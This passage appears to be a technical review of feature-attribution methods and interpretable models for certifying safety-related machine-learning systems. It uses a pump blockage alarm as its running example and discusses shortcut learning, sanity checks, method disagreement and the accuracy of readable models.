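| Method | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy when a signal is wrong | 40 runs through the test records, with ten shuffles per signal |
| Exact Shapley values | Each signal's share of one score | Up to 1,600 model runs per alarm, with 100 background records |
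| Integrated gradients | Each signal's share of the change from a baseline | 100 gradient calculations per alarm |
| LIME | Effect of small changes to one input | 5,000 model runs per alarm |
| Sobol indices | Share of the output's variance over the chosen ranges | 60,000 model runs, with 10,000 base samples |

A computer could do any of these calculations quickly for such a small model. But if the model took one reading per second from the last minute of each signal, it would have 240 inputs, and computing exact Shapley values would be infeasible unless the developers treated each signal's full minute of readings as one feature.

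### Sensor failures and physical checks

A simple use of these scores is to find the sensors whose loss would matter most. Permutation importance gives a first ranking, because shuffling a sensor's column shows what happens when the model receives the wrong values. The ranking is only preliminary because shuffled readings are still plausible, while a broken sensor may freeze at its last value or drop to zero. Engineers should therefore simulate the likely failures of the highest-ranked sensors and use the results to decide which ones need a spare or an automatic check.

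Follow-up tests of this kind are useful for any importance score. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025) describes a fault detector that reads a 500-point force curve. Its developers used Shapley values to find which phases of the curve mattered, then trained more models on curves with altered phases to see whether performance fell where the scores predicted.

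An assessor can also compare the scores with known physics. Vinuesa and colleagues argue that attribution could support certification, as structural inspection does, by showing whether a model uses physically meaningful features and behaves consistently with known laws. They suggest that a model that does both is more likely to work in new conditions. This is plausible, but their article is a position paper and does not test the claim.

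The check needs something to compare the scores with. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026), on rotating machinery, notes that an attribution map has no theoretical reference value, so an expert usually judges it by eye. Experts can find a reason for almost any pattern once they have seen it. It would be better for the pump's engineers to write down the expected direction and rough size of each effect before anyone calculates the scores.

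Flow's contribution to the alarm should rise as flow falls. The expected effect of motor current depends on the type of pump. A centrifugal pump usually draws less current when a blockage cuts its flow, but a pump that pushes out a fixed volume at each stroke usually draws more if the blockage is downstream. Inlet temperature should have little effect once the other signals are known, so the model needs investigation if temperature receives a third of the credit for most alarms. Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME can all support this check because their scores have a sign, whereas permutation importance and Sobol indices show only the size of an effect.

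### Cases in which attribution exposed a wrong cue

The best evidence for attribution methods is that they have found models that gave the right answers for irrelevant reasons. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) named this behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

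Researchers compared an older type of image classifier with a neural network on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both performed very well on test images, including those of horses. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score back through its layers to give each pixel a share of the score. The important pixels were on the horse and rider for the neural network, but mostly in the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming their source.

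The researchers confirmed the finding by changing the images. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's horse score but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from car to horse. The test set had not revealed the problem because its horse pictures had the same tags.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a similar fault in a medical application. Several teams had reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues trained their own in the same way, with 112,120 negative images from one American hospital and 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites. A network could therefore learn to treat any consistent difference between the two sources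 as a sign of the disease. They also built a second data set from one region of Spain, with 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images, which they expected to have less of this problem.

DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Networks trained on the first data set scored 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the other data set. For networks trained on the Spanish images, the score fell from 0.995 to 0.70.

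Attribution helped to explain the drop. The researchers used expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the position of the shoulders and the letters that radiographers use to mark left and right. In one test, the researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image, and the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that a change this large was very unlikely to be due to chance.

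In a more recent case, closer to industrial monitoring, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined models that inspect manufactured goods for defects. Their paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. One of the models stored images of defect-free products and raised an alarm when a new image differed too much from the most similar stored image. It achieved an F1 score of 0.92. The F1 score combines missed defects and false alarms into one figure, with a maximum of 1.

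Maps of the important pixels looked mostly reassuring, since much of the score came from the defect itself, but some came from the background. The researchers separated the contributions by level of detail and traced the background part to very fine detail unrelated to defects. This suggested that the model would be sensitive to how software resized the images. When they switched to a better resizing method, F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 per cent. A routine software update in a plant could cause a similar change, and ordinary tests on the old images would not reveal it.

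### Why finding a fault is stronger evidence than finding none

In each of these cases, the attribution map raised a suspicion and a direct experiment confirmed it. Once an experiment has shown that the model classifies a Ferrari as a horse when a tag is added to the picture, the accuracy of the map hardly matters. One confirmed example is enough to show that the model can depend on an irrelevant cue, and an assessor can reasonably refuse approval until the developers have dealt with it.

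A clean result cannot be confirmed in the same way, because an assessor would have to rule out every irrelevant cue over the whole operational design domain, including cues nobody has thought of. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) observes that most attribution studies inspect images one by one and assume that people will see the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed one in the neural network that had passed the horse test. They inspected its maps for all 20 types of object without noticing that it recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make the pictures square. They found this only when a program sorted the maps into groups.

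Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, tested the problem directly by training models with and without a known flaw. They used images of single cervical cells, many cut from the same microscope view. When cells from one view appeared in both the training and test data, test accuracy rose by 1.73 percentage points because the models had already seen cells from those views. Grad-CAM, a method that maps the image regions behind an output, placed 21.8 per cent of the attribution outside the cell for both the flawed and the sound models.

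The flaw seems to have involved colour. Changing the colours of each test cell to match a view that the model had not seen cut the advantage from 1.72 to 0.46 points. A map of important regions could easily miss such a cue, because the colour is in the cell, and a sound model would also use that region. The pump model could have the same problem. If a technician recalibrated the flow sensor just before most of the recorded blockages, the model might be responding to the small offset this left in the readings. Its importance chart would still show a high score for flow, as the engineers expected.

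Flaws in the labels can be just as hard to see. Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026), in *AquaSense-ICS*, studied models that monitor water systems. When they computed the labels from the same columns that the model read and split the records at random, one model scored a nearly perfect 0.9998. In a stricter test of attack detection, where later records and new types of attack were held back from training, no model did better than always answering "normal". If the pump's engineers had labelled every period with flow below 60 per cent as a blockage, the model would only have to learn that rule. It would again depend on flow, and its importance chart and test results would both look excellent.

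A clean result is stronger evidence when the method finds more of the faults that exist. Suppose one in five pump models depends on a wrong cue, and the assessor's method never reports a fault that doesn't exist. If it finds 60 per cent of real faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 20 to about 9 per cent. If it finds only 10 per cent, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. Developers can estimate the detection rate by training models with known faults, as Ghosh and colleagues did, and counting how many the method finds. The estimate will apply only to faults similar to those planted.

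## When do feature-importance scores mislead?

A correctly calculated feature-importance score can still mislead. Some methods produce much the same picture whatever the model has learned. More often, people use a score designed for one question to answer another, such as whether the pump alarm would keep sounding if flow fell a little further.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

An explanation of a model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea for saliency methods, which show attributions by highlighting the important pixels in an image.

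The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, working back from the output layer, and compared each new map with the original. The second trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of those labels. Such a network has only memorised its examples and does no better than guessing on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

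When the network's weights were replaced with random ones, maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did Grad-CAM's. But guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp boundaries in an image without using any model, produced strikingly similar pictures. Someone who saw a bird's outline in such a map might conclude that the network had recognised the bird.

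After the weights were randomized, the signs of the integrated gradients scores soon bore no relation to the originals, but their sizes still traced the bird. The sizes did so because the method multiplies each gradient total by the distance between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is normal readings, and a blockage moves flow far from normal but leaves inlet temperature close to it, flow will often get the larger score even from a pump model with random weights. An engineer who expected flow to matter would see nothing wrong with the scores.

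*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the results of the weight test depend on the task and the images. Its experiments used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to pick out that object. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures. A method that fails on one task may therefore be usable on another, and a method's success with photographs is weak evidence that it will work on pump signals.

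Developers still use the original weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of image classifier. The test takes little enough computation that an assessor could request it for the model under review. A pass shows that the scores depend on the model's weights, but the scores could still describe the model wrongly.

### A limit on what the scores can reveal

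*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to SHAP and integrated gradients however carefully developers calculate them. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the output from the baseline. It is linear if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of one function for each feature.

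An engineer who reads a score often wants to know how the model behaves near the current input, for instance whether the alarm score rises or falls as flow drops further. Suppose the engineer decides between two such behaviours from the attributions alone. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that:

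sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives one half for each, so it reaches the same limit.

Two versions of the pump model show why. Both give an alarm score of 0.10 at normal flow and 0.90 when flow drops to 60 per cent of normal and the other signals stay the same. With normal running as the baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients attribute the whole 0.80 increase to flow in both versions. These identical attributions don't reveal how differently the versions behave if flow drops further, to 55 per cent. The first version's score rises to 0.95, but the second's falls to 0.30 and its alarm stops, perhaps because its training records contained no blockage that severe.

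The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the family of possible models must include ones that combine any chosen behaviour near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Common neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

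The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so it does not show how the methods perform on typical ones. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight public data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the methods' scores could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by running each network on copies of the input in which the feature was changed by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

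The same work describes two ways round the limit. Engineers can use the gradient for sufficiently small changes, where it is reliable, and run the model repeatedly for larger ones. In one example with ten features, if the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs would find more than 90 per cent of the cases where a small change in the features matters, with no false positives. For the pump, engineers could start from each recorded alarm, lower the flow reading in small steps and plot the score, which would immediately reveal the second version. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that must vary together, so the approach is much more practical for four signals than for a thousand pixels.

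### Methods that disagree

Feature-importance methods often disagree about the same model output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used more than one method on the same output. Twenty-one often found that the methods disagreed, usually about which features ranked highest, their order or the direction of their effects.

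The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared about 95 per cent of their most important regions. But the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

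Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because they measure different things. Suppose the alarm score is 0.10 + 0.40a + 0.60v, where a is the drop in flow and v is the rise in vibration. At the alarm, a is 1 and v is 0.5. Shapley values measure how much each input contributed to the rise in the score, giving 0.40 for flow and 0.30 for vibration. LIME measures the effect of one further unit of each input, giving 0.40 for flow and 0.60 for vibration. The methods rank the inputs in opposite orders, but both are correct. An assessor who knows which quantity they need can choose between the methods, but few people seem to choose that way. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants said they encountered disagreements in their work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and only two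 proposed measuring faithfulness.

The freedom to choose an attribution method matters in certification because a developer can calculate six charts and submit the one that looks best. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree on it. That would remove the choice between conflicting charts, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Agreement is also weaker confirmation when the methods share assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions. If SHAP and integrated gradients both rank flow as the most important input, an assessor therefore has less evidence than two independent methods would provide.

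### Two sensors that always agree

Safety equipment often has duplicate sensors, which cause particular problems for Shapley values. Suppose the pump line has two flow sensors that always agree, and each reads low in half the records. The model uses only sensor 1, and outputs 1 when it reads low and 0 when it reads normal. When both sensors read low, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average output, so the two Shapley values must add up to 0.5.

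Calculating these scores requires an estimate of the model's output when only one reading is known. The conditional version averages the output over the records that match that reading. If sensor 2 is low, sensor 1 is low in every matching record, so the average output is 1. Either sensor alone raises the output from 0.5 to 1, and adding the other changes nothing, so each gets 0.25. Sensor 2 therefore gets half the credit, although the model never reads it.

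The interventional version fills in the missing reading from all the records, whether or not they match the known reading. Knowing sensor 2 now makes no difference, so sensor 1 gets the full 0.5 and sensor 2 gets nothing. But to calculate this, the program has to run the model with one sensor low and the other normal, a combination that never occurs.

The table compares this model with two others that give the same output on every real record.

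| Model | Interventional, sensor 1 / sensor 2 | Conditional, sensor 1 / sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only sensor 1 | 0.50 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Reads only sensor 2 | 0 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Outputs 1 only if both are low | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

An engineer who wants to know what happens when sensor 2 fails needs the interventional version, because a failure creates this kind of mismatch. The conditional version cannot distinguish the three models. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two earlier papers, one by Merrick and Taly and one by Janzing and colleagues, which show that the conditional version can give a large attribution to a completely irrelevant feature.

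The interventional version has its own weakness when the signals are physically linked. If a pump's motor current always falls with its flow, the program will still run the model on inputs that pair low flow with high current. The training data did little to shape the model's behaviour on such inputs, but that behaviour affects the score. Permutation importance has the same problem, since shuffling one column breaks its link with the others. Developers should therefore report which version they used, and could treat closely linked sensors as one feature.

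Feature-importance scores can also mislead after retraining. If two sensors always agree, a model can reach the same accuracy by relying on either, and chance may decide which. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, argues more generally that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete. An assessor of one fixed model can give up stability, because only the approved weights matter, but will need a new ranking whenever the developers retrain the model, even if the new version is just as accurate.

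### Counterexamples from logic

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one of the smallest sets of readings that guarantee an output, and irrelevant otherwise.

Suppose an alarm sounds if flow is low or vibration is high. Flow is now low and vibration is normal, so the alarm is sounding. Low flow guarantees the alarm by itself, so vibration is irrelevant by this definition. If all four combinations of readings are equally likely, the average output is 0.75, counting an alarm as 1 and no alarm as 0. Knowing that flow is low raises this average to 1, while knowing only that vibration is normal lowers it to 0.5. The Shapley values are 0.375 for flow and −0.125 for vibration, so vibration gets a nonzero score even though it is irrelevant.

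*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports cases in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one does not. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to Shapley values averaging over some sets of features that should not count.

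A defender could answer that −0.125 is reasonable, because normal vibration does make an alarm less likely when flow is unknown. The dispute is partly about what "important" should mean. An operator who wants to know which reading set off the alarm needs the logical definition, and a Shapley value can point to the wrong sensor. The proofs establish that functions with this problem exist, but *A Refutation* leaves their frequency in trained models to future research.

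### Deliberate deception

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could also mislead an assessor deliberately, by supplying a heavily biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look innocuous. Recalculating the scores might not reveal the bias, so the assessor also needs to test the model directly and have access to the training data, the code and the development records.

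Honest developers can also produce flattering charts if they try several baselines and keep the one that makes most sense to them. To guard against this, the developer and assessor can simply agree on the method, the baseline and the records before anyone sees a score.

### Can people find a wrong cue without a warning?

Attribution maps have exposed models that relied on source tags and X-ray markers. But an assessor usually doesn't know which cue to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help when the cue is unknown.

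The researchers added one of three cues to the training images for a single category: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images made it assign more than 85 per cent of them to that category. For a model to count as sound, that figure had to be below 10 per cent for all three cues.

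The first part of the work compared attribution maps by computer. When a flawed model was given an image with a tag, its map should have highlighted only the tag. Across four methods and the three sets of images, similarity to this ideal map ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. But the maps of sound models, which did not use the tag, scored almost as high, from 0.41 to 0.81. For the dog photographs, plain gradients scored slightly higher with sound models than with flawed ones. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

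False alarms of this kind make both a flag and a clean result less informative. In the earlier example, one pump model in five had a fault, and the method found 60 per cent of the faults with no false alarms. If it also flagged 40 per cent of the sound models, a flag would raise the chance of a fault only from 20 to 27 per cent, and a clean result would lower it to 14 per cent instead of 9.

In the second part, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible wrong cues. Participants saw either the model's outputs alone or the outputs with one kind of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts such as "stripes", or the training images that had most influenced the output. The table gives the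 median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The maps did have some effect. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the flawed model 3, while those who saw only outputs rated it 4. But a 3 means undecided, and an assessor has to accept or reject the model. Only the group given both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed model.

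*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare different kinds of method on that task. Even if it is right, people would not always notice a difference that a program can measure.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested only images, and they note that their results may not carry over to other data, such as readings over time. Four pump signals are easier to inspect than a photograph, but the small offset left by recalibrating a flow sensor, as in the earlier example, would be more like the blurred background than the tag.

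### What defenders propose

Developers can respond to these findings by testing each explanation for faithfulness. They change the features with the highest scores and check whether the output changes more than when they change other features. If it doesn't, the scores are wrong, but a larger change may occur because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) avoids this problem by training new models with and without the top features. However, like any retraining test, it does not examine the model to be approved.

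Planted cues provide a firmer check because the developers know the right answer, but methods do not perform equally well on every cue. Adebayo and colleagues describe a similar study of text models, by Bastings and colleagues, in which a method's success depended on the task, the cue and the data. A benchmark for the pump alarm should therefore use faults that could occur on a pump line, such as a drifting sensor or a change in how technicians label the records, and report false alarms as well as detections.

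Error bars would also help. LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate their scores from random samples, so a second run can give different numbers. If temperature scores 0.03 with an uncertainty of 0.05, that score is too uncertain to rank it above or below a signal that scores 0.02. But error bars cover only the sampling error. Krishna and colleagues found that the methods still disagreed when they used enough samples for the scores to settle, and when they calculated exact Shapley values for one data set.

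Feature-importance scores are easiest to defend when they are used only to raise questions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes this position, treating explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Most of the failures above do much less harm when scores are used this way, because a direct test follows. A misleading score is more dangerous when a safety case uses it as proof that an input such as temperature has no influence, because the score may then replace the test.

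### From one output to a failure rate

Even a perfectly faithful score doesn't show whether the model's output is reliable. Suppose the pump alarm sounds with flow at 58 per cent of normal, and the score correctly attributes the alarm entirely to flow. The alarm is right if weed has blocked the intake, but false if an operator has partly closed a valve. The readings may be identical in both cases, and the attribution would then be the same too.

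Missed blockages are even harder to catch this way, because engineers usually ask for an explanation when an alarm sounds, and a missed blockage doesn't set one off. Suppose the model raises the alarm only when flow drops below 60 per cent, and every attribution describes this rule exactly. The engineers would still need records of real blockages to find out how many damage the pump before flow drops that far.

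## Is a model that people can read directly better evidence?

Developers can avoid many of the problems with feature-importance scores by building a model that needs no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that they should do this whenever a decision could seriously affect people's lives. Her examples come mostly from criminal justice and medicine, but the argument applies equally to an alarm that protects safety equipment.

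### The argument for readable models

Rudin first argues that a separate explanation cannot match a complicated model exactly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell when. It may also rely on different inputs from the model. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict rearrest, with a simple formula that included race, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

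This objection applies best to methods such as LIME, which put a simpler formula in place of the model. An exact Shapley value is a correct answer to a narrower question, not an imitation of the model. Rudin's other objection, that a map of the important pixels leaves out what the model does with them, applies to more methods. She shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute".

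People usually accept a black box (a model too complicated to follow, or one its owner keeps secret) because they expect it to be more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. The larger gains came from reading the results and correcting the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no readable model has similar accuracy.

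The opposing view is that accuracy also matters for safety. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that many practitioners are reluctant to sacrifice accuracy and prefer to explain a black box afterwards. Suppose an unreadable pump model misses one blockage in a thousand and a readable one misses three. Over ten thousand blockages, the readable model would miss twenty more, and being readable would not make up for any harm that caused. But the developers would first have to show that the difference exists. If they have records of only 200 blockages, they should expect the unreadable model to miss an average of 0.2 and the readable one 0.6, so a test on those records will probably not show which is more accurate.

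### What engineers can inspect

A short decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. In a tree for the pump, the first question might be whether flow is below 70 per cent of normal and, if so, the next might be whether vibration is above 1.5 times normal. Each path through the tree is a complete rule, so engineers can test both sides of every threshold as they would in conventional code. A tree three questions deep has at most eight rules, and one six deep has at most 64. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) limits trees to a depth of six because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of branching points and endpoints.

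A generalised additive model learns a separate curve for each input and adds the results. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) points out that graphs of these curves show exactly how the model calculates its output. A widely used version, the explainable boosting machine, builds its curves from many small decision trees.

Developers can also constrain a model so that its output moves in only one direction as a reading changes. If the alarm score can never fall as flow falls, an alarm at 60 per cent flow guarantees one at 55 per cent, as long as the other readings stay the same. This guarantee holds even if nobody can read the rest of the model. The constraint rules out the earlier pump model, whose alarm stopped at 55 per cent. It also lets one test cover a range of inputs, which testers of digital systems cannot normally assume. But the constraint must be physically correct.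 A score that never falls as motor current falls would suit a centrifugal pump, but not a fixed-volume pump with a downstream blockage.

The fourth option combines a physics-based model with a learned correction. For the pump, an equation could estimate the expected flow from pump speed and pressure, and a neural network could adjust the estimate for wear. Suppose the alarm sounds when measured flow is more than 15 percentage points below the adjusted estimate, and the developers limit the adjustment to 5 points either way. Flow more than 20 points below the equation's estimate will then always raise the alarm, whatever the network has learned. An assessor can concentrate on the equation, its sensors and the limit. Vinuesa and colleagues similarly argue that if a learned part of a turbulence model represents one well-defined physical quantity, its purpose is clear even when its internal workings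 are not. Argonne National Laboratory's diagnosis tool for nuclear plants also relies on physical equations.

### The pump alarm as an additive model

Written as an additive model, the pump alarm calculates:

score = −5 + f₁(flow) + f₂(vibration) + f₃(motor current) + f₄(inlet temperature)

The alarm sounds when the score is above zero. Suppose the pump is centrifugal and training produced the curves in this table.

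| Input | Learned curve | Engineer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Rises from 0 at normal flow to +5 at 50 per cent, then drops to +2 at 40 per cent | Accept down to 50 per cent; reject the drop, because a worse blockage should not look safer |
| Vibration | Rises from 0 at normal to +2 at twice normal | Accept, if tests on this pump show the same pattern |
| Motor current | Rises from 0 at normal to +1 when current is 20 per cent low | Accept for this type of pump |
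| Inlet temperature | 0 below 12 °C, rising to +2 above 20 °C | Reject, because it reflects the season when weed grew |

Suppose a blockage reduces flow to 70 per cent, raises vibration to 1.5 times normal and lowers current by 10 per cent. These readings contribute 3, 1 and 0.5 to the score. In warm water the score is +1.5 and the alarm sounds, but in cold water the score is −0.5 and it does not. An engineer can find this fault in the model by hand, before anyone has recorded a blockage in cold water.

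The engineer can also change the model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a medical model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk from pneumonia, and notes that an expert could correct it by setting the asthma term to zero. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents a tool that lets doctors redraw the curves in such a model one at a time. But if the pump's engineers delete the temperature term, the score for this blockage becomes −0.5 in summer too, and the alarm misses it all year. They would have to refit the other curves or lower the threshold, then measure the missed blockages and false alarms again.

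A curve can also show flaws in the data that an importance chart does not. If the engineers had labelled the records using the 60 per cent flow rule from the earlier example, the flow curve would probably have a step at exactly 60 per cent.

Additive models lose some of this clarity when inputs act together. For example, low flow may be normal when the pump runs slowly, but separate curves for flow and speed cannot express that. Developers can add a term for each pair of inputs, which people usually view as a coloured map. According to *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), D inputs have D(D − 1)/2 possible pairs. Four signals therefore have 6 pairs, but reading each signal once a second for a minute gives 240 inputs and 28,680 pairs.

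Even a single map can be hard to check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms learned by common methods, including the explainable boosting machine, have such irregular contours that practitioners cannot compare them with what they know. He restricts each term to a simple hill-shaped function. On six data sets, his models were about as accurate as standard additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them. An assessor should therefore ask to see the curves, because the model type alone does not show whether people can read them.

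### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

Several comparisons support Rudin for tabular data, where each row is a record and each column a feature. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability in 68,500 runs. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, found no significant difference on average between additive models and neural networks. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that, on a large health survey, an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.8439.

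Results on a broader benchmark, *TabArena* (2025), are less favourable. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 99 methods on TabArena's 51 data sets. For each method listed, the table shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method on each data set was.

| Method | All 51 data sets | The 13 that predict a quantity |
|---|---|---|
| TabAbax, pretrained on artificial tables | 11.1% | 3.3% |
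| LightGBM, many decision trees | 17.1% | 10.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Linear model | 33.8% | 38.7% |

The explainable boosting machine is only slightly behind LightGBM overall, but the benchmark's ratings imply that LightGBM would beat it on about 71 per cent of all the data sets, and on 89 per cent of those where the task is to predict a quantity. The best methods have also improved. In the 2025 results, the corresponding gaps to the best method were 8.3 per cent for LightGBM and 14.4 per cent for the explainable boosting machine. New pretrained models probably account for much of the increase in these gaps, and they make Rudin's claim harder to defend because nobody can read them as a set of curves.

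The simplest models can fall much further behind. *XNNTab* (2025) compares a decision tree with XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. The decision tree's F1 score, averaged over categories, was 0.787 against XGBoost's 0.815 on one data set, but 0.448 against 0.638 on another.

Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. The explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, were best at predicting quantities. The researchers also held back a quarter of the range of outcomes from training and tested the models on it, much as if the pump model had been trained without any severe blockages. The same methods stayed ahead, while decision trees dropped in the ranking. Performing better than the other methods doesn't show that the leaders were safe to use outside their training range.

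Readable models have more trouble with images and raw waveforms. A vibration sensor may take 10,000 readings a second. The 4,000th reading has no fixed meaning, since the same knock could arrive a moment earlier or later, so a separate curve for each reading would explain nothing. Engineers can reduce the waveform to a few meaningful quantities, such as the strength of vibration at the pump's rotation speed, but this may discard signs of an unfamiliar fault. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy.

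### Do readable models help people find errors?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features, but both versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment.

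People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but no better than others at deciding when to follow it. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who could not.

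A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth experiment reproduced the original effect, but the effect disappeared when the researchers warned people that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suggest that the formula overloaded people with information, so they didn't notice the strange combination of rooms.

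Other studies give mixed results. *NODE-GAM* (2021) cites work by Kaur and colleagues, in which people answered questions more accurately with an additive model than with SHAP explanations, and a study by Hegselmann and colleagues, in which doctors could interpret additive models. But *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), found that people drew the most unsupported conclusions, often with too much confidence, from the explanations they understood best. The 200 participants saw accurate explanations of decision trees and logistic regression, a simple additive model.

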